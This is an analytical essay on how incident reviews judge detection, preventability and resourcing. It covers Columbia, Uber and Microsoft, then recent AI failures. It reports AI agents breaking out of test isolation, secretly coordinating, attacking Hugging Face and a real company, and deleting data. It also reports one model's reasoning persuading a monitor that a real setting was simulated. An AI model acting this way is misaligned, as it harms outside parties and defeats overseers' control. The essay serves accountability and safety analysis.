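NASA had detected the defect. It knew about foam strikes, and staff raised concerns about the one on Columbia while the shuttle was in orbit. The Board found that NASA had become too relaxed about equipment that behaved unexpectedly, as it had before the shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986. Before that accident, NASA and its contractor had repeatedly seen problems with the booster seals and come to regard them as an acceptable risk.

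Other warnings were more general. In 1989 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, calculated that if each flight had a 98% chance of success, there was an even chance of losing a shuttle within 34 flights (0.98^34 ≈ 0.5). The calculation was a good reason for caution, but it did not identify the foam. A reviewer who treats such forecasts as detection will count almost every accident as detected.

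The Board's work on resources is a model of how to ask who allocated them. The shuttle programme lost about 40% of its purchasing power in a decade, while NASA as a whole lost 13%. The programme's workforce, including contractors, fell from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002. The Board traced these cuts to decisions at several levels:

- The White House and Congress kept NASA's budget almost flat.
- NASA's leaders decided to keep all their major programmes and run them more cheaply.
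- In 1994 the White House budget office ruled that any overspending on the International Space Station had to come out of the money for human spaceflight. The shuttle was the only other large programme in that category.
- For 1997, Congress gave the shuttle the full $3.15 billion that the president had requested. NASA then moved $190 million of it, or 6%, to the space station.

NASA could fairly complain about its overall budget, but it could not blame Congress for the $190 million the shuttle program lost in 1997. In 1994 its administrator, Daniel Goldin, had also dismissed staff warnings that cuts would affect shuttle safety as "a bunch of crap". An employee who heard that might well have decided not to ask for more money.

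Lack of money can also make a defect harder to detect. SlashGear's *The Columbia Disaster*, a later summary, says the Board blamed the poor launch footage on staff cuts, underfunding and badly managed lenses. NASA employees also complained to the Board about the pressure to launch a space station component by 19 February 2004, a date NASA had agreed with Congress.

These findings establish that the programme was short of money and who was responsible for the shortage. The budget figures alone don't show that anyone asked for money to fix the foam and was turned down.

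Preventability was harder to prove at this level. After Challenger, a presidential commission recommended a safety office with direct authority across NASA and a flight rate that matched NASA's resources. NASA set up the office without giving it that authority. A stronger safety office was therefore a known and available measure, but nobody can test whether it would have saved Columbia. The Board relied instead on the similarities between the two accidents. NASA had appointed new directors at its spaceflight centres after Challenger, yet the same weaknesses returned, which suggests that the cause was more than a few bad managers.

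The Board's chairman, Hal Gehman, described the organisational cause as the loss of NASA's "system of checks and balances", as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. The Board made 29 recommendations and wanted NASA to carry out 15 of them before the shuttle flew again.

### Uber and the tests of what would have prevented a death

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The car's operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It lists as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired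 by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between labels such as vehicle and bicycle and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Its designers had also not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

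Uber knew that people jaywalked. It trained operators with motorised dummies that imitated jaywalkers, and operators met real ones on the road. In this sense, the company had detected the danger long before its car failed to recognise Herzberg.

Uber also knew that some operators used their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them by watching videos from inside the cars, then retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. But it recorded only the checks that found a violation, so investigators could not calculate how common the problem was. The 18 violations could have come from 20 checks, which would have been an emergency, or from 2,000, which would have suggested occasional misconduct. Uber said it checked infrequently, usually after someone had reported a possible violation. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash.

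The investigators had good evidence that the death was preventable because they could compare the crash with several alternatives.

| Measure | Result | Available that night? |
|---|---|---|
| An attentive operator | Would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to brake or steer | Yes |
| The Volvo's own emergency braking | Volvo's simulations suggested it might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. In a British test with a dummy, the car stopped in time or slowed significantly | Built into the car, but Uber had switched it off |
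| Uber's software from September 2018 | In Uber's simulation, it braked more than four seconds before the original impact | No |

The first comparison is the strongest. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, and police braking tests showed that an operator who braked as hard as possible within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time.

Uber had disabled the Volvo's automatic braking because that system's radar might interfere with the radar Uber had added. After the crash, Uber changed its own radar's frequency and left the Volvo's system on. This shows that the conflict could be fixed, but not how quickly Uber could have found the fix. The later software is weaker evidence. It shows that engineers could solve the problem, but a reviewer couldn't fairly blame Uber for not using software it didn't yet have in March.

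The death also followed a staffing decision. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. It then gave both jobs to one person, saying that a new tablet had made recording simpler and that the change let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

Uber had the staff and used them to expand its testing. Its self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division and no manager who worked only on safety. After the crash, it created a safety department and returned to two people per car. This suggests Uber chose other priorities rather than lacking resources in general. To find that Uber had refused resources, a reviewer would also need evidence that someone had requested them, such as a supervisor asking to keep the second person.

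### Microsoft and the stolen key

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. They downloaded about 60,000 messages from the US State Department alone. They used a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 to forge tokens, the digital passes that prove a user has logged in. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software made it work for business and government accounts too.

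The Cyber Safety Review Board brought together government officials and private experts to investigate major cyberattacks. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred".

The State Department, a Microsoft customer, detected the intrusion before Microsoft did. It paid for a premium service that logged access to mailboxes, and its analysts had written an alert, called "Big Yellow Taxi", to look for unusual activity. The alert had produced false alarms before, and this activity could also have been normal, but the analysts investigated and called Microsoft the next day. A busier team might have dismissed the warning, even though the decision looks easy in hindsight.

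Microsoft did not detect these forged tokens because it had no alert for old keys and no check that would have caught them. Failing to detect them was not a defence, because the company could have built both.

The Cyber Safety Review Board reached its finding on preventability by going through the attack and asking which missing measures would have interrupted it:

1. If Microsoft had kept replacing its consumer keys, or had finished automating their replacement, the 2016 key would no longer have worked in 2023. An alert about old keys could have prompted staff to retire it.
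2. If Microsoft had found the flaw that let consumer keys open other accounts, the hackers could not have used this key to reach the State Department's email.
3. If Microsoft had checked for tokens that its own system had not produced, it could probably have stopped or detected the attack itself.

The board interviewed other cloud companies about the protections they already had, so it avoided judging Microsoft by later standards. Google, for example, changed its keys automatically where possible and recorded many of its tokens in a database when it issued them so that it could recognise a forgery. At least one major provider used each measure the board recommended.

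Microsoft did not know how the hackers had obtained the key. The board could still call the intrusion preventable, because the attack needed several conditions and removing one would have stopped or limited it. But without knowing how the key was stolen, Microsoft could not be sure that replacing it would prevent future attacks, because the hackers might still have had a way to steal the new one.

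Missing records also hampered the victims. Microsoft first told the Commerce Department that hackers had entered its email on 21 June, but logs later showed that they had been there since 6 June. The department had not bought the premium service, so the extra logging covered only what happened after Microsoft switched it on. The board recommended that cloud companies include security logs in their basic service and keep records of access to important keys for at least two years after the keys expire.

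On resources, the board took Microsoft's decisions as evidence that the company gave security too little priority. Microsoft had automated key replacement for business accounts and intended to do the same for consumer accounts, but had not. It replaced consumer keys by hand until 2021, when this process contributed to a major outage, and then stopped replacing them altogether.

That is a reasonable inference, but the board's findings about Microsoft don't include a refused request or a budget for the unfinished automation. They show that the work waited, but not who decided this or which project went ahead of it. The board nevertheless advised Microsoft to consider delaying new features until it had substantially improved security, so that the two would not compete for resources. Bill Gates had told all staff in 2002 to choose security over features, and the board concluded that the company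 had drifted away from that instruction.

In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, a post about his work on the board, Joyce (2024) reported that Microsoft had since made a significant effort to improve its basic security and replace outdated technology.

### Whether a review should assign blame

Many software companies hold blameless postmortems after incidents. Google's *Postmortem Culture* describes a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, the response, its causes and the work needed to prevent a repeat. In a blameless postmortem, staff can describe their mistakes without fear of punishment, and reviewers ask why an action seemed sensible at the time. Engineers who expect punishment tend to leave out details, so managers know less about how people work and the conditions that led to the mistake remain.

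The NTSB similarly does not assign fault or liability, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil lawsuits for damages. These protections don't guarantee candour. The Uber operator told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. Streaming records and data from the tablet contradicted her. She had reason to be guarded, because the police were also investigating and the protection covers only civil suits.

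Critics object that a blame-free review can protect the wrong people. If a report concludes that "the process" lacked staff, the executive who sent the staff elsewhere doesn't have to explain that decision. The Cyber Safety Review Board instead criticised Microsoft's security culture directly and recommended that the chief executive hold senior officers accountable for improving it. Shostack + Friends Blog's *CSRB Report on Microsoft* calls the report "a well-earned rebuke" and argues that the board had given the company the benefit of the doubt.

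Both sides could cite Microsoft's slow correction of its mistaken explanation of the theft. In September 2023 the company wrote that the hackers had probably found the key in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when it fails. It soon realised that it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key, and it admitted this to the board in November. It corrected the public statement only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. When the board asked how it was deciding whether to publish a correction, Microsoft replied that an answer would reveal confidential legal advice. Fear of liability may have made the company less open, as supporters of blame-free review would expect. But getting the correction also took persistent questions from a body that could criticise the company publicly.

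Reviewers should probably approach the three questions differently. To learn whether anyone detected a defect, they need engineers to admit ignoring an alert or misreading a test, so reviewers should protect engineers who do. Decisions about resources are usually deliberate and often recorded in budgets and minutes, so reviewers can name the manager responsible without a confession, and the manager should have to defend the choice.

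Protection should not extend to people who hide evidence or knowingly break an important rule. Uber prohibited phone use and had trained the operator in its policies, so it is hard to regard her watching television for 40 minutes as an innocent mistake. But punishing her alone would not have reversed the decisions to put only one person in the car and turn off the Volvo's automatic braking. The managers who made those decisions also needed to be held accountable. That is harder when a company investigates itself, as OpenAI and Anthropic often do, because the reviewers may have to criticise the executives they work for.

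## What reviews of recent AI failures found

Most of what outsiders know about recent AI failures comes from the companies responsible for them. OpenAI and Anthropic have given dates for many of the warnings they received but have said little about budgets or refused requests. The question about detection is therefore the easiest of the three to answer, and the one about resources is the hardest. Two of the four cases below happened in tests of hacking ability and one in conversations with paid contractors. Only the fourth involves a product open to the public.

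| Case | Setting | Detected? | Preventable? | Unresourced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Internal tests | Yes, but the warnings did not reach the right leaders | Probably | Not established |
| Claude models attack outside systems | Tests built by a partner company | Not for months | Yes | Not established |
| Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers don't run | Contractors' conversations | Not for eleven months | Probably | Not established |
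| Flagged ChatGPT conversations wait for review | Public product | By software; how soon a person looked is not known | Depends on the conversation | Alleged |

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's staff noticed worrying behaviour three times before the company's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents had begun leaving messages for one another on an internal service. The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

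| Date | What staff noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders in charge of incident response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to a hacking test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
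| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had administrator control of the internal service | Engineers took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the routes they knew about. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19–21 July | Staff noticed suspicious activity and linked it to Hugging Face a day later | OpenAI told Hugging Face, began containment and disclosed the incident |

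The intrusion took place from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI noticed it six days after it ended. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.

Someone at OpenAI therefore knew of the defect more than six weeks before the intrusion. The agents should have been working in isolation, and a team had seen that they were not. Responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of it when they dealt with the outage eight days later.

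The advice of 27 June is easier to criticise in hindsight. The models were taking a hacking test, in which network scanning is expected, so the on-call staff may have treated the alert as harmless activity from an approved test. But the activity had spread beyond the isolated computers set aside for the test, which was a good reason to stop the run and find out why.

It is harder to say which measure would have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI's engineers closed the known routes on 5 and 6 July but did not fix close variants, and the agents found another flaw in the same software. If OpenAI had stopped the run on 27 June, it might have started a similar one the next day. Keeping the hacking tests switched off after 5 July would have prevented the attack for as long as the pause lasted, because the attack came from those tests. OpenAI restarted them two days after discovering that agents had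 taken over one of its services, before the leaders in charge understood what the agents had been telling one another. OpenAI could have paused the tests for longer, which would probably have prevented this attack but delayed measuring the models. The production prompts and other protections that OpenAI later tested might also have helped.

Waiting to fix the defect may have made it worse. OpenAI notes that it trained the research model behind much of the attack while the message board and unintended internet access existed. If an agent scores better after getting help from other agents, training makes it more likely to seek such help again. The overlap in dates doesn't prove this happened, but it gives developers a reason to stop training as soon as isolation fails, since a network fault could otherwise affect the model's weights.

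OpenAI's account of the weeks before the intrusion mentions no refused request for staff or money. Engineers closed the known routes within two days, so the company evidently had people to do that work. It seems to have lacked someone whose job was to connect the three warnings. Its plan includes a more centralised incident response process.

OpenAI concluded that, with hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". This is a mild admission that detection could have been better, and it doesn't identify who should have acted. OpenAI was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents in training and testing when it published the report.

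Outside reviewers could not establish what OpenAI's staff knew, and when, so the account of this is the company's own. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. This covered the agents' behaviour during the attack but left out the sighting in May, the advice of 27 June, the discoveries of 5 July and the days before OpenAI noticed the intrusion. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped to validate key findings, but it did so as an adviser to OpenAI.

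### Anthropic's four test incidents

Anthropic began checking its hacking tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) from tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. It disclosed three incidents on 30 July.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, added a fourth incident that the search had missed. It happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked some. Staff discovered the missing transcripts in August while collecting material for an outside review by METR, which improved the company's own review.

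All four incidents happened in exercises built by the same partner company. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The incidents involved seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded users' data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts, then stopped when it realised that they were real. When Anthropic reran that model from earlier points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

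After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

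Finding all four known incidents is encouraging but doesn't show that the search would catch nearly every such incident. A search that catches 47% of them would find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Anthropic also knew about the four incidents when it designed the search, which makes them a weaker check than incidents planted by someone else. Nor are the four a complete count of Claude's misbehaviour in hacking tests, because Britain's AI Security Institute reported another incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic planned to assess that incident separately.

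Nobody at Anthropic appears to have recognised any of the four incidents at the time, and the one from January went unnoticed for about seven months. The company's testing before release did not show that anything this serious was possible. Anthropic had never run a hacking exercise that both contained conflicting evidence about whether the setting was real and had no solution within the permitted targets.

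Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as designed. Someone could have checked this before the test by trying to open an outside website from inside each environment.

The company later ran its current safeguards on the three main transcripts to see which would have stopped the models:

- The cyber classifiers of Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents.
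- The classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode, which block dangerous actions that the model takes on its own, would have blocked two.
- New monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have caught two but missed Mythos 5, because its reasoning persuaded the monitor that the setting was simulated.

A monitor that reads a model's reasons can be misled by them. Anthropic showed the results of individual actions to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the reasoning that came before, and these copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. A monitor that judges the evidence separately from the model's explanation might therefore do better, although this experiment did not test one.

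It is not known whether the checks lacked resources. Anthropic's security effort in the spring had overlooked evaluations. This suggests that evaluations were a low priority, but it doesn't show that anyone had asked for staff to inspect them and been turned down.

**Anthropic also withdrew its first explanation.** In July it said that the incidents were closer to operational failures and that Claude had apparently believed its targets were part of a simulation. It had relied heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. After further experiments, Anthropic concluded in September that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards the convenient answer, and conceded that its earlier claims had been too strong.

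After the correction, the repair had to include the model's training as well as the network's isolation, because a model with biased reasoning may act the same way the next time its isolation fails. Anthropic had also given Congress the first explanation, that the failure was operational. Its letter, listed by Nathan Calvin in Mowshowitz's account of their exchange, called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". The company later walked this back, and Dario Amodei agreed that it could have handled the matter better.

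Anthropic made the error partly because it wanted to publish quickly. It published its first account a week after it began searching, when it had read the transcripts but not yet run most of the experiments. Publishing early let other developers start looking for the same problem sooner than if Anthropic had waited until September. The company could have avoided both the error and the delay by reporting in July what the models did and leaving the explanation open.

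### Representative Casar's criticism

US Representative Greg Casar (2026) told Anthropic in a letter dated 2 September that its reply to the questions he had sent on 10 August was insufficient. Anthropic had not released the logs he wanted and, by his account, had not fully answered most of the questions. He had asked how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container, the restricted space in which it runs. He also asked whether anyone had collected network records from the tests, and whose job it was to read them.

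Casar's main criticism was that nothing in the reply suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The dates support this criticism, since the earliest incident disclosed by then had gone undetected for about three months, and Anthropic started searching only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar was also right to ask whether Anthropic could confirm that there were only three incidents, because it announced a fourth a week later.

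Some of Casar's other complaints are weaker now. Anthropic's September assessment gave the results of the follow-up experiments, and the company published the full Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its analysis. Anthropic had assured Casar that the safeguards on its products would have prevented all three incidents, and he objected that nobody outside the company could test this. The later results partly support this claim, since one set of classifiers would have blocked all three, though Anthropic ran that test itself.

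A single member of Congress cannot force a company to produce documents; that normally takes a committee subpoena. The independent check on these incidents therefore depends on METR. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR receives transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees can share confidential information with it. The agreement had an initial term of eight weeks, which the two organizations could extend, and Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary.

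The eight weeks following the September announcement ended in early November. METR's 20 October and 5 November reports on Anthropic cover other subjects, and it is unclear whether METR has finished investigating the incidents.

### Eleven months without biological-weapons classifiers

Anthropic disclosed a different kind of failure in its August *Risk Report* (2026), a regular assessment of the dangers its models pose. In May 2025, it had begun releasing models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. Most of the people using these platforms did not work for Anthropic, although the platforms were neither a public product nor a test of the models' abilities.

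The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access to models without the filters and produced some 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations instead of choosing between prepared answers. Outside vendors had hired and vetted them, and many vendors had no screening that could keep out someone who wanted to build a bioweapon. Anthropic wrote that such a person could probably have got a job testing the models for dangerous answers.

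The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It stopped the classifiers from blocking anything and switched off the logging, so no reviewer received a warning. For eleven months, Anthropic's defect did not count as known under the definition used here.

After discovering the gap, the company had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written in the original conversations and flag harmful biological content.

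| Transcripts flagged as high risk | Number |
|---|---|
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| From contractors' deliberate safety tests | 378 |
| Other | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 |

Staff read the 62 and a random sample of 30 of the safety tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the danger to the public, partly because most of the conversations were short.

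This is reasonable evidence that contractors did not misuse the models on a large scale. It depends on how well Sonnet 5 flagged risky conversations, because The Next Web describes no human check of those it passed as safe. If Sonnet 5 caught four out of five risky conversations, for example, it would have missed about 15 in addition to the 62 that staff read. Checking a random sample of the unflagged conversations would reveal a high miss rate, but the sample would have to be very large to find a few dangerous conversations among so many.

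A simple weekly test could probably have prevented the gap. An engineer could have sent a prohibited request through every route to the model and checked that the classifier blocked it. This would have worked even with logging switched off. Anthropic seems not to have run such a test on these platforms because it had not seen them as a risk. Its first Risk Report, published in February while the gap was still open, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

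That suggests a mistake in deciding what to check. It isn't evidence that a manager refused to pay for the checks, so the answer to the resource question is again "not established". Anthropic has since raised its February assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low" and acknowledged an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". That conclusion is sensible, because a company that overlooked one route for eleven months may have overlooked others.

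A second failure on the same platforms shows how much a quick response depends on detection. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had obtained an API key and were using models for purposes outside their work. The company contained the problem within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. But the route had been open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without classifiers that blocked biological content. According to the Risk Report, nobody took model weights or reached customers' data.

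The 90 minutes reflect well on the staff who responded, but the several weeks matter more for assessing the danger. The company learned of the problem only because an outsider reported it.

### ChatGPT's queue of flagged conversations

OpenAI's software flags some ChatGPT conversations for human review, such as those that suggest a user may hurt someone. The Observer has reported claims by former staff that the review team was small and had a backlog of months.

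If they are right, this is the only one of the four cases in which understaffing was central to the failure. But their account is still an allegation, and no public records show how many conversations were waiting for review, how many people reviewed them, whether managers had refused to hire more reviewers, or whether anyone was harmed while a warning went unread.

A queue grows whenever warnings arrive faster than people can review them, as happened with Anthropic's training environments. An invented example shows how long a new warning might then wait. Suppose 18,000 conversations are in the queue, the software flags another 300 a day, and ten reviewers each read 25 a day. If they read the conversations in order of arrival, the delay for a new one is

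wait = conversations in the queue / conversations reviewed per day = 18,000 / 250 = 72 days

Two more reviewers would raise the team's output to 300 conversations a day. That would stop the backlog from growing, but a new conversation would still wait 60 days. To clear the backlog, the company would have to hire more than two reviewers or find a faster way to dismiss false alarms.

Urgent cases can be read quickly even when the average wait is long. If the software ranked conversations by danger and reviewers always began at the top, they could read the worst three each day within hours while thousands of milder ones went unread. The accuracy of the ranking would then matter more than the size of the backlog, because a dangerous conversation wrongly ranked low could still wait for months.

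OpenAI has published a figure for the last step of this process, referral to the police. It referred more than 200 cases in the third quarter of 2026, or about 15 a week (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). OpenAI gave no baseline, so readers cannot tell whether this was an increase. They also cannot tell how long OpenAI took to make each referral after a warning, which could have been the same day or two months later.

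Rijo also reported that ChatGPT will now withhold practical details about weapons from teenagers even when they show no violent intent, and that OpenAI can now end conversations fixated on violence. These measures may reduce harm without OpenAI having to wait for a reviewer, but they don't address the former employees' claims.

Reports are due to begin in early 2027. To settle the allegation, they would need to include the number of conversations waiting for review, the number reviewed each week, and the time from a flag to the first human review, with the most serious cases counted separately. Establishing that the team was denied resources would also require internal evidence. To link a particular injury to a delay, an investigator would have to show that an earlier review could have led to a step that prevented the injury.

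### Who controlled the reviews

Even a competent, honest reviewer can miss the decision that mattered if the company chooses which weeks or documents the reviewer sees. This happened when OpenAI limited a review to the period from 7 to 13 July. Redactions do less damage when the reviewer can point them out, because readers then know that something is missing.

METR's work at Anthropic shows how much the terms can vary, even between the same two organisations. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of that report. Two METR publications in November, on the automation of research, drew on much more internal data. On 15 October, Anthropic had announced a third arrangement, under which METR's staff work inside the company.

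| METR's work | What METR could see | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the misalignment section, 20 October | The internal Risk Report | Could veto the review or remove any part of it |
| Two publications on automated research, 5 November | Extensive internal data | Could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so |
| Employee-level access, announced 15 October | Tools and systems broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk staff | Cannot block publication; can remove only limited kinds of information |

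Anthropic removed nothing from the October review. After hearing the company's comments, Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes, which did not affect their conclusions. But they describe the review as relatively lightweight. Reviewers who have only the company's own report can check whether its argument is coherent, but they are unlikely to find an incident that the report omits.

METR saw far more in the November study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, but it could not publish most of its best evidence. It was still free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing but have to trust METR's judgement of it.

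Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that helping other developers speed up would have increased the danger that worried METR. This is a plausible reason for withholding facts about research methods, but it would be a poor reason for withholding who saw a safety warning and when, because that information would not help a competitor build a better model.

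The access announced in October fixes several of these weaknesses. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They may publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can remove customers' data, legally privileged information and certain details of how its models are built from these assessments. METR may describe what the company removed and say publicly whether it agrees, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic has also encouraged its employees to talk to METR as they would to colleagues working on the same risks, which should help most with the resource question.

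McCandlish says the study behind the November redactions began earlier and was separate, so those redactions don't show how the new terms work. It is also unclear how much Anthropic could have removed under the new terms. Some of the redacted evidence might count as details of how a model is built, but the rest doesn't clearly fit the categories that CNA and UA.News list.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also sets conditions for the evaluators, who need expertise in testing advanced models and should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. Bank inspectors have legal authority, but METR has access because Anthropic agreed to give it. The White House accord that Anthropic signed in September, which promises outside auditors or evaluators, is also voluntary. OpenAI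 has promised a similar arrangement.

Finding the classifier gap required testing the contractors' platforms directly. The faulty setting produced no logs, so an evaluator looking at the same screens as Anthropic's staff would have seen nothing wrong. METR's published reviews of the August Risk Report cover misalignment and automated research, but not the section on biological weapons. The Next Web noted in August that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could demand an outside audit of the reports but had not done so.

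Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5 to review part of the draft report, with access to internal messages, documents and code. In 24 minutes, the model produced several criticisms, which Anthropic published and called fair. One was that a section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Another was that the company had removed an entire incident from the public version when it could have described it in general terms. These objections were useful, but Mythos 5 was not an independent reviewer, because it is Anthropic's own model and was one of the models whose risks the report assessed.

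SecureBio, a biological safety non-profit, is better qualified to examine the classifiers. Anthropic has placed it on the lowest of three access levels, where evaluators do narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish. Evaluators on the middle level see more and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator so far on the highest level.
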